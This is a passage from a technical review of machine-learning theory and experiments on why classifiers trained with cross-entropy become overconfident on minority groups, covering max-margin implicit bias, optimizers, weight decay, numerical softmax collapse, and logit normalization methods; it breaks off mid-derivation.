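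Early stopping here means running gradient descent from zero weights until the training loss first falls to that of w*, or of a version of w* that keeps only its most important components. As the training set grows, the model's expected cross-entropy on new data approaches the lowest possible value, and its calibration error approaches zero. When w* has finite length, the excess cross-entropy shrinks at least as fast as ln(n)/√n, where n is the number of training examples. The theorem guarantees that a good stopping time exists, but nobody could apply this stopping rule directly because it requires knowing w*.

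Wu and colleagues prove that if the weight norm grows without bound during training and the direction converges, the expected cross-entropy on new data goes to infinity. The calibration error stays above exp(-C||w*||_Σ), where C is a constant and ||w*||_Σ is the standard deviation of the true logit x·w*. This holds for any limiting direction, even that of w*, as long as the model's output still varies between inputs. Suppose the true probability of a label is 0.8. As the scale grows, the model's probability for that label goes to 1 or to 0, which leaves a squared error of 0.04 if the model favors the likelier label and 0.64 if it doesn't.

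A simulation with 2,000 dimensions and 1,000 training examples illustrates the theorems. The variance of input i is 1/i², and the first 100 components of w* equal 1 while the rest are zero. Even w* would misclassify about 29% of new inputs. On new data, cross-entropy and error rate both came close to their best values at a suitable stopping time, and rose once the model began to fit all the training labels.

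Changing the scale can't affect the error rate, so late training also made the direction worse in this simulation. Another theorem in the paper covers a class of problems in which any classifier that fits every noisy training label needs exponentially many examples to come close to the best error rate, while early stopping needs only polynomially many.

These results don't transfer directly to shortcut learning, because Wu and colleagues' model has no groups or shortcut, and the results depend on noise in its labels. In Waterbirds, the bird almost always determines the label, so a classifier with the right direction would be better calibrated at a larger scale. But even without label noise, the classifier's own errors are enough to make calibration fail on a minority group. If the limiting direction misclassifies 40% of a group whose labels are certain, the squared difference between the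 predicted and true probabilities eventually approaches 1 for each of those errors, so the group's calibration error approaches 0.4.

Early stopping can also preserve the shortcut. In the four-point dataset with a 90% correlation, if training stops when the shortcut's contribution peaks, the classifier is about 89% confident and right 90% of the time on data like the training data, but it misclassifies every minority example. Stopping when average calibration is best can therefore be one of the worst choices for minority groups.

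### When minority examples become more common

A classifier can be well calibrated on average even if it gets every majority-group example right and every minority-group example wrong. Such a classifier becomes overconfident as soon as the share of minority examples rises.

The table compares two classifiers that get every majority example right and every minority example wrong. One is calibrated on the training distribution and uses only a shortcut that is 90% reliable. The other is the private-coordinate separator at scale 10.

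| Minority share of new data | Accuracy of both | Shortcut only: confidence | Shortcut only: loss | Separator at scale 10: average confidence | Separator at scale 10: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 90% | 0.33 | 99.96% | 0.57 |
| 50% | 50% | 90% | 1.20 | 99.8% | 2.83 |
| 90% | 10% | 90% | 2.08 | 99.7% | 5.10 |

Most of the gap between confidence and accuracy after the shift comes from relying on the shortcut. When minority examples make up half of the new data, the gap is 40 percentage points for the calibrated classifier and 50 for the separator. Logit growth adds at most 10 points, because confidence can't exceed 100%. Logit growth has a larger effect on the loss, which more than doubles, and on any decision where 99.7% confidence leads to a very different choice than 90%.

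A classifier can be confidently wrong about some groups even without a distribution shift. In CelebA, 98% of the men are non-blond in both the training set and the test set, so a classifier that used only gender would be well calibrated for men on new photographs. But it would mislabel every blond man with 98% confidence. Average calibration does not reveal this, because blond men are too rare to affect it much.

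Octadion and colleagues found a similar effect in their prediction sets, which use one score threshold for all groups. They varied how often label and shortcut agreed in the test data, from 95% down to 50%, without adjusting the threshold. Coverage of the worst group (the share of its images whose set includes the right label) changed by at most 3.7 percentage points. Its coverage was already low before the mixture changed, but the group was too small to lower the average much. In the Waterbirds experiment where coverage of waterbirds on land was 51%, that group made up 2.5% of the data used to set the threshold, so overall coverage could reach the 90% target if the other groups averaged 91%.

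### Measured confidence on minority groups

The most direct measurements come from Jones and colleagues, who plotted the distribution of signed confidences in each group. They defined signed confidence as half the logit gap, positive for a correct prediction and negative for an error. Their five datasets were Waterbirds, CelebA, two text collections and a set of chest X-rays. On all five, the worst group's distribution was shifted toward confident errors compared with the average.

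On Waterbirds, the worst group's distribution also had a longer tail on the side of the errors (skewness -0.30) and a larger spread than the other groups' distributions. On the chest X-rays, the skewness of the worst group's distribution was nearly the same, at -0.33. This group consisted of patients with fluid around the lungs but no chest tube or other support device, who may not have been diagnosed or treated yet.

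Jones and colleagues also explain why raising the confidence threshold lowered accuracy in CelebA's worst group. They assume that a group's signed confidences have a symmetric distribution that meets a mild condition on its shape, which the normal distribution satisfies. They prove that raising the threshold then steadily improves the group's accuracy if it starts above 50%, and steadily worsens it if it starts below 50%. For example, the worst group in Sagawa and colleagues' CelebA results had 41% accuracy. With normally distributed confidences, that accuracy would fall to 33% if the classifier abstained whenever its confidence was less than one standard deviation from zero, and to 26% at two standard deviations.

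Even where a threshold helps the worst group, it may help other groups more. On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, abstaining on half of all examples raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second-worst. Jones and colleagues compared each classifier with a hypothetical one that made the same numbers of correct and incorrect predictions but spread its abstentions evenly across groups. The real classifiers did substantially worse on the worst group than the hypothetical ones.

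Jones and colleagues improved the rankings with group DRO, a method that uses training group labels to minimize the loss of the worst-off group. The worst group's distribution of confidences then looked much more like the average, and raising the confidence threshold generally improved accuracy in every group. Rescaling could not have changed the rankings, so the improvement must come from a change in what the models relied on.

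The coverage results of Octadion and colleagues also mainly concern ranking. One of their scores is one minus the probability of the candidate label. With two classes, multiplying all logits by ten would not change how this score orders the labels, and because the threshold adapts to the scores, the prediction sets would stay the same. This score gave the same overall pattern as the one used for their main figures. Low coverage of waterbirds on land therefore indicates that the right label often ranks too low, but it doesn't show how close to 1 the wrong label's probability is.

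Coverage of the worst Waterbirds group ranged from 51% to 82%, depending on which pretrained network supplied the image features. On CelebA, coverage of the worst group was between 80% and 82%. Using a separate threshold for each group raised all of these figures to 85–89% without retraining. With a single threshold, retraining only the last layer on group-balanced data raised the lowest figure from 51% to 85%.

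*Change is Hard* (2023), a benchmark for shifts in the mixture of groups, includes expected calibration error but defines it as an overall difference between confidence and accuracy, with no breakdown by group. Jones and colleagues show confidences as distributions, and Octadion and colleagues measure coverage instead of probability calibration. None of these studies gives the average confidence on misclassified waterbirds on land or shows how it changes during training. For standard image benchmarks, the evidence that minority errors are disproportionately confident is therefore stronger than the evidence for a particular level of confidence, such as 99.7%.

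Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025), in *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, observed near-certain predictions in models trained with a shortcut, though not on minority groups. They sorted handwritten digits into three classes, colored the training images by class, and tested groups of three networks on uncolored zeros, a digit left out of training. When the color matched the class in 95% or 100% of training images, each network was almost fully confident on most of the zeros, but the networks often disagreed about the class. Without the color shortcut, confidence varied widely between images.

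Checking for disagreement between networks can miss confident shortcut errors because, as Wimmer and colleagues warn, networks can agree on the same shortcut. For a waterbird on land, they are more likely to agree than disagree, because each has learned to associate the land background with landbirds.

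## What carries over to deep networks, other optimizers and finite training

Soudry and colleagues' theorem applies to a linear classifier trained by plain gradient descent with small steps, for unlimited time and in exact arithmetic. Image classifiers meet none of these conditions. Most of these differences do not stop the logits from growing, but the direction that training approaches becomes much less predictable.

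Gradient descent cannot come to rest at any finite weights that classify every training example correctly. This part of the linear theory needs almost no assumptions, and it holds whatever the earlier layers look like. Most classifiers compute their logits linearly from the previous layer's outputs, so multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by a number greater than 1 multiplies every logit by that number. If the network already classifies every training example correctly, this lowers the loss on all of them, so the gradient is not zero. This argument doesn't prove that the weights go to infinity or show which direction they take.

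### Homogeneous networks

A network is homogeneous of order L if multiplying all its weights θ by any positive number c multiplies its output by c^L:

f(cθ; x) = c^L f(θ; x).

ReLU networks without bias terms have this property, with L equal to the number of layers. Doubling every weight in a three-layer network of this kind multiplies its logits by eight and leaves its predicted labels unchanged. As in a linear model, where L = 1, the direction of the weights determines the predicted labels, and their scale affects only the size of the logits.

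Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, study the normalized margin, which is the smallest margin in the training set divided by ||θ||^L. Their analysis starts once the training loss is low enough to guarantee that every training example is classified correctly. From then on, they prove that

- the training loss goes to zero and the weight norm to infinity;
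- a smoothed version of the normalized margin never decreases;
- any direction the weights approach is that of a stationary point of the problem "minimize ||θ||² subject to a margin of at least 1 on every training example".

The smoothed version replaces the smallest margin with log(1/loss), where the loss is the sum of e^(-margin) over the training set. It can't decrease, which follows from splitting a small training step into a part along θ and a part perpendicular to it. The part along θ only rescales the network, and it raises log(1/loss) by at least the same proportion as it raises ||θ||^L. The perpendicular part lowers the loss further without noticeably lengthening θ, so the smoothed margin rises whenever θ changes direction.

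The weight norm grows only as (log t)^(1/L), but the logits depend on its L-th power, so the logit gaps still grow roughly as log t. In a ten-layer network, going from a thousand steps to a million doubles log t, so the logit gaps roughly double while the weight norm rises by about 7%. The logits can therefore keep growing even when the weight norm is nearly constant.

The proof covers ReLU networks only if the training steps are infinitely small. For steps of ordinary size, it requires the network's output to be a smooth function of the weights, which rules out ReLU networks.

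Lyu and Li also trained a convolutional network on MNIST for 10,000 epochs. They increased the learning rate as the loss fell, because the margin grew very slowly when the learning rate was constant.

| Epoch | Training loss | Normalized margin | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.00006 | 99.3% |
| 107 | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.00013 | 99.3% |
| 935 | 10⁻¹²⁰ | 0.00046 | 99.2% |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁸⁸² | 0.00118 | 99.1% |

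The last loss corresponds to a logit gap of about 2,000, compared with 23 at epoch 38. The normalized margin grew 21-fold and the network became more robust to small pixel changes, but test accuracy fell slightly. There was little room for improvement on this task, so the result is only weak evidence about harder ones.

### Networks that are only nearly homogeneous

Many modern networks have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Skip connections break homogeneity because different parts of the output scale with different powers of the weights. For example, if the output is w·x + a ReLU(w·x), doubling all the weights doubles the first term and quadruples the second.

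*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to near-homogeneous networks of order M, in which the highest power of the weights dominates when the weights are large. If the training loss becomes small enough relative to the deviation from homogeneity, the norm of the weights goes to infinity, their direction converges, and the normalized margin rises almost steadily. Under an additional smoothness condition, which ReLU units don't meet, the limiting direction is a stationary point of the margin problem for the highest-order part of the network.

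The conditions for near-homogeneity cover bias terms, max pooling, many common activation functions and residual networks without batch normalization. They exclude normalization layers and softmax attention. The usual Waterbirds and CelebA experiments use the standard ResNet-50, which contains batch normalization, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. It also doesn't apply to typical transformers, which contain both normalization layers and softmax attention.

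The theorem also guarantees little about training runs of realistic length. It proves that an approximation of the normalized margin rises, and the bound on the approximation's relative error shrinks as (log t)^(-1/M). For ResNet-50 without batch normalization, M is 50, so halving the bound would require log t to grow by a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵.

### Why the margin doesn't identify the feature

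A stationary point of the margin problem is always the best solution in a linear model, but Vardi points out that in a deep network it may not even be a local optimum. Even if we knew that training had found the best solution, we still wouldn't know whether the network used the bird or the background, because the margin is measured relative to the size of the network's parameters, and which feature needs the smallest parameters depends on the architecture.

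Networks without any nonlinear units make this easy to see, because they all compute linear functions of the input. Vardi reports that if training drives the loss of a fully connected linear network to zero, the network ends up with the same separator as an ordinary linear model. The outcome is different for a diagonal network, in which each input feature passes through its own chain of weights. With two layers, the output is

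w₁v₁x₁ + w₂v₂x₂ + ... + w_d v_d x_d,

so feature i has an effective weight β_i = w_i v_i. The smallest parameters that produce this weight have w_i and v_i equal in size, and their squared norm is 2|β_i|. The margin problem in parameter space therefore minimizes the sum of the absolute effective weights, while the linear model minimizes the sum of their squares.

This difference can decide whether the classifier uses a shortcut. In the private-coordinate example with 20 exceptions, the linear model's maximum-margin separator gets 78% of each majority margin from the shortcut. The diagonal network's maximum-margin solution ignores the shortcut, because the stable feature alone needs a total absolute weight of 1, while the shortcut needs 2.4 (0.1 for itself and 2.3 to memorize the exceptions). With seven exceptions or fewer, the shortcut needs less total weight than the stable feature, and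 the same network would rely on it completely.

### Large steps

The linear theorem assumes steps small enough for the loss to fall at every step. People often train with larger steps, which make the loss go up and down. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression at the Edge of Stability* (Wu, Braverman and Lee, 2023) proves that a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy on separable data still approaches the maximum-margin direction with any constant step size. The loss eventually falls as 1/t and the error in the direction as 1/log t, the same rates as for small steps. The proof assumes that the support vectors span the same space as the full dataset.

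The weight vector is the sum of a component along the maximum-margin direction and a perpendicular remainder. Growth along the maximum-margin direction raises every margin, so that component grows forever. Any perpendicular movement raises the margins of some support vectors and lowers those of others, so the remainder has a best value and settles there.

With exponential loss, large steps can make training diverge, likely because the loss is so steep on misclassified examples. At a margin of -10, its slope is about 22,000 in size, so one overshoot can cause a much larger one. The slope of cross-entropy never exceeds 1 in size, which limits how far one misclassified example can push the weights.

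### Adam and other ways of measuring the weights

Adam divides each weight's step by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradients have been, so weights with small gradients move about as fast as weights with large gradients. In the simplest version, called sign descent, every weight moves by the same amount, and the sign of its gradient determines the direction.

*The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 proof that on separable data Adam leads a linear model to a different maximum-margin separator than gradient descent does. Adam's separator has the largest margin for a given limit on the absolute value of any weight. This holds only while the small constant that keeps Adam from dividing by zero is negligible. Once the gradients are much smaller than that constant, Adam's steps become proportional to the gradients, as in gradient descent.

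The table applies all three ways of measuring the weights to the private-coordinate example. It shows the margin that each maximum-margin separator gives a new minority example.

| What the separator minimizes | Training that favors it | 1 exception | 20 exceptions | 300 exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute weights | Gradient descent, diagonal network | -1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sum of squared weights | Gradient descent, linear model | -0.95 | -0.57 | 0.60 |
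| Largest absolute weight | Adam, linear model | -0.79 | -0.79 | -0.79 |

In the last row, the number of exceptions makes no difference. Memorizing another one uses another weight, which doesn't increase the norm as long as it is no larger than the rest. This is an extreme case, because every memorized detail in this dataset has its own weight. Still, it suggests that Adam would make more shortcut errors than gradient descent when exceptions are common.

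Other optimizers correspond to other norms. Vasudeva and colleagues cite a similar result for homogeneous networks, that each method in the steepest descent family approaches stationary points of a margin problem with its own norm. One such method, spectral descent, measures a weight matrix by its largest singular value, which is the most the matrix can stretch an input. Muon, a recent optimizer for weight matrices, takes steps that approximate spectral descent, so we might expect it to favor a large margin relative to that norm. As with Adam, the norm alone doesn't determine which image feature the network uses.

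### Does the optimizer change reliance on shortcuts?

In experiments by Vasudeva and colleagues, networks trained with Adam relied on shortcuts less than networks trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the opposite of what the linear example suggests. In one experiment, they trained a two-layer network with each optimizer to separate images of the digit 0 from images of 1 and 2. A small patch in the corner was red in images of 0 and green in the others. They trained both networks to the same loss and then swapped the patch colors in the test images.

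In another dataset, Dominoes, the top half of each image shows a 0 or a 1 and the bottom half shows a car or a truck. The vehicle determines the label, and the digit matches the label in 95% or 99% of training images. The table gives accuracy on the digit task and worst-group accuracy on Dominoes.

| Test | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Digits with swapped patch colors | 66.6% | 86% |
| Dominoes, 95% agreement | 0.8% | 14.2% |
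| Dominoes, 95%, last layer retrained on balanced groups | 71.0% | 84.7% |
| Dominoes, 99% agreement | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Dominoes, 99%, last layer retrained on balanced groups | 60.4% | 71.4% |

Adam did better on Dominoes, but its network still got about 86% of the worst group wrong at 95% agreement. Retraining the last layer helped far more than changing the optimizer. Both networks had evidently learned features of the vehicles, but their original last layers gave these features too little weight.

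Vasudeva and colleagues also report higher worst-group accuracy with Adam than with SGD on Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets. Some of the difference on the two image datasets may come from tuning, because they tried four combinations of learning rate and weight decay for Adam but took the SGD settings from earlier work. Adam doesn't always help, as the task with two interlocking curves showed.

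Vasudeva and colleagues analyze a two-layer ReLU network on data where one class forms a single cluster and the other forms two. The best boundary is bent and uses both input coordinates. Gradient descent turns every unit toward the first coordinate, which has the stronger relationship to the label, and produces a straight boundary. Sign descent ignores the relative size of the gradients, so many units also learn the second coordinate. The proof uses a loss that decreases linearly with the margin, so examples keep their influence as their margins grow. The explanation therefore concerns which features a network learns, not which separator cross-entropy approaches in the limit.

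### Weight decay

Weight decay typically adds a penalty of λ/2 times the squared weight norm, so the total loss has a minimum at finite weights. Beyond some point, scaling up the weights increases the penalty more than it reduces the cross-entropy.

The two-dimensional example used earlier to illustrate the linear theorem shows where this point lies. A weight vector mŵ gives all four examples the margin m and has squared norm m²/2. With exponential loss averaged over the examples, the total is e^(-m) + λm²/4, which is smallest when

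m e^m = 2/λ.

| λ | Margin at the minimum | Confidence | Time to reach this margin without weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.9 | 0.98 | 25 |
| 0.0001 | 7.8 | 0.9996 | 1,300 |
| 0.000001 | 12.0 | 0.999994 | 83,000 |

Weight decay bounds the logits, but the bound rises by about 4 each time λ falls by a factor of 100. At λ = 0.0001, which Vasudeva and colleagues used for SGD on Waterbirds, the bound in this example still allows near-certain predictions. In a short training run, the logits may never get close to the bound.

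Lyu and Li cite earlier proofs that, in linear models and homogeneous networks, the direction of the penalized minimum approaches the maximum-margin direction as the penalty strength λ goes to zero. A small penalty therefore limits the scale of the weights but doesn't remove a shortcut that the maximum-margin direction relies on.

### Training that stops early

Even without weight decay, ordinary training ends far from the theoretical limit. At a constant learning rate, the gap grows logarithmically, so reaching the gap of 2,000 in Lyu and Li's experiment would take on the order of e²⁰⁰⁰ steps.

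The starting weights can therefore matter in practice even when they don't affect the limit. Vardi describes a result for diagonal networks trained only until the loss reaches a fixed value, such as 10⁻¹⁰. If the initial weights are large enough, training stops at the solution that minimizes the sum of squares rather than the one the network would eventually approach. In the private-coordinate example with 20 exceptions, stopping there would produce a classifier that gets new minority examples wrong instead of one that ignores the shortcut.

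Vardi also mentions Shamir's proof that, long before its direction converges, a linear classifier has a large enough margin on enough of the training data to generalize well. But this guarantee concerns average performance. A classifier could have large margins on 95% of the Waterbirds training set without having them on any minority example.

### When a probability rounds to 1

Computers store numbers with limited precision. When e^(-gap) is small enough, they round 1 + e^(-gap), the denominator of the two-class probability, to exactly 1. The table gives the gap at which this happens and how long the two-dimensional example takes to reach it with average exponential loss and no weight decay.

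| Number format | Gap at which the probability becomes 1 | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit (half precision) | 7.6 | 1,000 |
| 32-bit | 16.6 | 8 million |
| 64-bit | 36.7 | 5 × 10¹⁵ |

If the prediction is right, the computed loss is then exactly zero, and so is the gradient for the correct class's logit. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues call this softmax collapse in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025). The logits of the wrong classes can still receive tiny gradients, so training doesn't necessarily stop altogether.

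Prieto and colleagues studied grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but begins to generalize only much later. Their main task was addition modulo 113, and the hardest setting used 40% of all pairs for training. With more training pairs and no weight decay, test accuracy began to rise, then stopped improving once softmax collapse set in. This happened earlier with 32-bit than with 64-bit softmax calculations. Artificially setting the correct-class gradients to zero had a very similar effect, which supports the view that the loss of those gradients was the cause.

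They traced the collapse to growing logits. After the networks had fitted the training set, the updates increasingly pointed along the existing weights, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9 in the output layers. Such updates mostly rescale the logits. Prieto and colleagues then removed this component by subtracting from each gradient its projection onto the weights:

∇L - (θ·∇L / θ·θ) θ.

With this change, the networks generalized without the long delay. Weight decay also led to generalization, but only later, because at first larger logits reduced the loss by more than they increased the penalty.

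In a second test, they replaced softmax with StableMax, which grows linearly instead of exponentially for positive logits. Networks trained this way also generalized without weight decay, even though their weight norm kept growing. But StableMax changes the loss as well as the rounding. If the two logits are z and -z, the probability of the wrong class falls roughly as 1/z², so the loss has a polynomial tail, and training can approach a different direction even in exact arithmetic. The comparison between 32-bit and 64-bit calculations is therefore cleaner evidence for the role of rounding.

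The results on these tasks show that growing logits can stop a network from finding a better solution. But none of the tasks included a shortcut feature, so the results don't show that preventing this growth would lead an image classifier to use the bird instead of the background. The stopping point comes from rounding in the usual software, not from cross-entropy itself. Lyu and Li reached a loss of 10⁻⁸⁸² by rewriting the calculation so that very small losses did not round to zero.

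### What holds for deep networks

| Claim | Status | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| No finite weights that fit the training set minimize cross-entropy | Proved | Any network with a linear last layer and no weight decay |
| Logit gaps grow without limit, roughly as log t | Proved | Homogeneous and near-homogeneous networks, once the loss is small enough |
| The weights approach a stationary point of a margin problem | Proved | The same networks, with extra smoothness conditions in some cases |
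| The normalized margin rises in networks with bias terms | Observed, and proved for some | Convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 |
| After fitting the data, updates mainly rescale the logits | Observed | Small networks on grokking tasks, most clearly in the output layers |
| Adam reduces reliance on shortcuts compared with SGD | Observed | Several benchmarks, with almost no effect on Dominoes at 99% agreement |
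| Training always finds the largest possible margin | False | Deep networks may approach other stationary points |
| The training data alone determine the final direction | False | Architecture and optimizer matter, and so do the starting weights in finite training |
| Logits grow for as long as training continues | False | Weight decay bounds them, and rounding can stop their growth |

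## What logit normalization changes and what it leaves in place

Weight decay and rounding can stop the logits from growing, but larger logits would still lower the cross-entropy of every correctly classified example. Logit normalization (LogitNorm) changes the loss so that making the logits larger no longer lowers it. Wei and colleagues designed LogitNorm to improve out-of-distribution detection and tested it on ordinary image datasets without a built-in shortcut.

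### A loss that ignores scale

LogitNorm divides each logit vector f by its norm and by a fixed temperature τ, then applies cross-entropy. For an example of class y,

loss = -log [ exp(f_y / (τ||f||)) / Σ exp(f_i / (τ||f||)) ].

The normalized vector always has length 1/τ, so the loss depends only on the direction of f. With τ = 1, a correct prediction has a loss of 0.43 whether its logits are 1.5 and 0.5 or 15 and 5. After training, the model makes its predictions from the raw logits.

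Because f and cf have the same loss for every positive c, the derivative of the loss with respect to c is zero. At c = 1 this derivative equals f·∇loss, so the gradient is perpendicular to the logit vector. The full formula is

∇loss = [(p - e) - (u·(p - e)) u] / (τ||f||),

where u is f divided by its norm, p is the softmax of u/τ, and e has a 1 for the true class and zeros elsewhere. The second term in the brackets removes the part of p - e that points along the logits. The division by ||f|| means that inputs with large logits receive smaller gradients.

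In a homogeneous network, multiplying all the weights by a constant only rescales the logits, which leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient is also perpendicular to the weight vector. Prieto and colleagues imposed this condition explicitly in their grokking experiments. With infinitely small steps, the weight norm would never change. A perpendicular step of ordinary size lengthens the weight vector slightly, by Pythagoras' theorem, and weight decay shortens it. The scale of the raw logits therefore depends on the learning rate, the weight decay and the starting weights.

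LogitNorm still allows probabilities very close to 1 in the training loss. For CIFAR-10, Wei and colleagues set τ to 0.04, so every normalized vector has length 25, about twice the average logit norm of their network trained with cross-entropy. At that length, the true class can receive a probability within about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ of 1. A large τ would make the loss hard to reduce. With ten classes and τ = 1, the highest possible probability is 24%, which leaves a loss of 1.42 even when the logits point in the ideal direction.

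### The 2022 results

Wei and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and measured how well its softmax confidence separated CIFAR-10 test images from six other image collections. They set a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 images and measured the share of unfamiliar images it accepted. This false-positive rate averaged 49.5% after training with cross-entropy and 15.7% after training with LogitNorm. Classification accuracy was almost the same, at 94.75% and 94.69%.

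The gain varied with the type of unfamiliar image. The false-positive rate fell from 50.3% to 8.0% on photographs of house numbers and from 60.2% to 31.6% on photographs of places. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the rate on photographs of places fell only from 81.1% to 80.2%.

Part of the gain does not require retraining. The energy score, which uses the logarithm of the softmax denominator instead of the highest probability, lowered the cross-entropy network's average rate on CIFAR-10 from 49.5% to 26.8%. With the same score, LogitNorm reached 19.1%, so its advantage shrank from 34 percentage points to 8.

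The LogitNorm network's raw probabilities were badly calibrated. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 67%, compared with 3.2% for the cross-entropy network. It was right about 95% of the time, but its average confidence was about 28%. Temperature scaling reduced its calibration error to 0.4%. It also reduced the cross-entropy network's to 0.7%, so most of the improvement came from choosing a suitable scale.

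### Small logits are not enough

If large logits caused the poor detection, any method that shrank them should help. Wei and colleagues tested this by training with ordinary cross-entropy plus a penalty proportional to the logit norm. The table compares average logit norms on CIFAR-10 and the house numbers. The confidence columns give the highest softmax probability that ten logits with the listed norm can produce.

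| Training loss | Norm, familiar images | Norm, unfamiliar images | Highest confidence, familiar | Highest confidence, unfamiliar | False-positive rate, six collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 12.80 | 10.91 | 0.99999 | 0.9999 | 49.5% |
| Cross-entropy with norm penalty | 1.90 | 1.74 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 57.6% |
| LogitNorm | 1.48 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 15.7% |

The penalty shrank the logits almost as much as LogitNorm did, but detection was worse than with plain cross-entropy. LogitNorm differs in that familiar images had three times the norm of unfamiliar ones. With the penalty, the ratio was only 1.09, lower than the 1.17 for cross-entropy.

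The formula for the loss doesn't explain this gap, because training never uses unfamiliar images and the loss on familiar images is the same at any norm. Wei and colleagues show why cross-entropy favors large logits, but they leave a rigorous explanation of LogitNorm's success at detection to future work.

### Feature collapse and an extended version

In *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined the features that enter the last layer to find the source of the gap. Even with cross-entropy, unfamiliar images tended to have shorter feature vectors than familiar ones. In their measurements, the logit norm was roughly proportional to the length of the feature vector, so dividing the logits by their norm is similar to dividing them by that length. They argue that LogitNorm therefore ties confidence to an image's distance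 from the origin of the feature space and pulls features toward the origin.

They also offer a proof that, apart from the bias terms, the logit norm lies between two multiples of the feature norm. The lower limit can fail when there are more features than classes, because the last layer can map some long feature vectors to logits near zero. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, for example, has 512 final features and only ten classes. The evidence for rough proportionality therefore comes from the measurements.

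LogitNorm also left the features with almost no variation along several directions. Ding and colleagues call this dimensional collapse and suggest that it discards information that other detection methods need. *T2FNorm* (2023) reports that LogitNorm did worse than cross-entropy when used with the detection method DICE on a DenseNet.

Their alternative, ELogitNorm, divides the logits by the average distance from the feature vector z to the decision boundaries around the predicted class c:

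D(z) = average over other classes i of |(w_c - w_i)·z + b_c - b_i| / ||w_c - w_i||.

Here w_i and b_i are the last-layer weights and bias of class i. If the biases differ, an image near the origin may not be near every boundary. An image far from the origin can still lie on a boundary. The method needs no temperature, but it loses part of LogitNorm's invariance to scale. Without biases, doubling the last layer's weights doubles the logits and leaves D(z) unchanged, so larger weights in that layer again lower the loss on correctly classified examples.

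Ding and colleagues compared the three losses on ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes. Each score below is an AUROC, the probability that a random familiar image receives higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one. "Near" unfamiliar images resemble the training classes more than "far" ones do.

| Unfamiliar images | Cross-entropy | LogitNorm | ELogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near: SSB-hard | 72.1% | 67.5% | 70.5% |
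| Near: NINCO | 80.0% | 81.7% | 83.2% |
| Near, average | 76.0% | 74.6% | 76.9% |
| Far, average of three collections | 85.2% | 91.5% | 93.2% |

Both normalized losses clearly help with far images. For near images, LogitNorm did worse than cross-entropy on average, and ELogitNorm's small advantage came entirely from NINCO. LogitNorm also lowered the near score on CIFAR-100 from 80.3% to 78.5%, but raised it on CIFAR-10 from 88.0% to 92.3%. The 2022 results on CIFAR-10 are therefore a poor predictor of results on harder comparisons.

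The retest also showed slightly lower accuracy with logit normalization. After 100 epochs on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 95.1% with cross-entropy, 94.3% with LogitNorm and 94.5% with ELogitNorm. After 200 epochs, ELogitNorm matched cross-entropy and LogitNorm was 0.3 percentage points lower.

Calibration again depended on the scale used for prediction. With raw logits, the calibration error was 3.3% for cross-entropy, 58.7% for LogitNorm and 26.7% for ELogitNorm. When Ding and colleagues divided the logits by the same factor as in training, the error fell to 4.1% for LogitNorm and 1.8% for ELogitNorm. Both errors are still higher than the 0.7% that Wei and colleagues obtained from cross-entropy with temperature scaling, although the networks and training schedules differed.

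### Rescaling after training

Temperature scaling usually divides the logits by the constant T that minimizes cross-entropy on held-out data. T is above 1 for an overconfident network, but it was below 1 for the LogitNorm network, whose average confidence was 28%.

LogitNorm can be seen as using a different temperature, τ||f||, for every input. But it does so during training, where the choice affects which features the network learns. To see how much normalization can do without that effect, Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, applied it to 84 finished ImageNet classifiers. Their method subtracts the average logit μ from each logit and divides by a p-norm:

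f' = (f - μ) / ||f - μ||_p, where ||v||_p = (Σ |v_i|^p)^(1/p).

The largest entry of the normalized logit vector f' serves as the confidence, which is used to rank predictions so that a classifier can abstain on those most likely to be wrong. A high p makes the norm depend mostly on the largest logits, and the best p is chosen using held-out data.

For 58 of the 84 classifiers, the new ranking was noticeably better than the softmax ranking. EfficientNet-V2-XL's score improved from 0.44 to 0.17, where 0 is a perfect ranking and 1 is a random one. Tuning an ordinary temperature for cross-entropy reached only 0.35, but tuning it for the ranking itself reached 0.20, so much of the gain came from choosing the right objective. No method meaningfully improved the ranking for the older VGG16.

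Cattelan and Silva found that networks with very high softmax probabilities tended to rank their errors well, while networks with more evenly spread probabilities ranked them badly, so overconfidence was not the cause of the bad rankings. They suspect the cause is training techniques that soften the labels, which can leave too much probability on classes unlikely to be right. Dividing the logits by their p-norm, with a high p, reduces the influence of those classes.

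The gains persisted under some distribution shifts. On ImageNetV2, a newly collected test set, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 80.8% to 69.8%. If the model abstained when its confidence was low, it could get back to 80.8% while answering 76.2% of the images using softmax confidence, or 78.7% using the normalized logits. These results may not carry over to minority groups, because a shortcut that points to the wrong class is a different kind of shift from new photographs or the image corruptions that were also tested.

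On a two-class problem such as Waterbirds, this form of normalization cannot rank predictions by confidence. After subtracting the average, the two logits are g/2 and -g/2, where g is the gap between them. Their p-norm is proportional to |g|, so dividing by it gives every image the same confidence.

### Two classes and a shortcut

LogitNorm has a related problem during training. Suppose a two-class model has no bias and always produces opposite logits, g/2 and -g/2. Their norm is |g|/√2, and the normalized gap is √2/τ in favor of whichever class the model predicts. The loss can take only two values:

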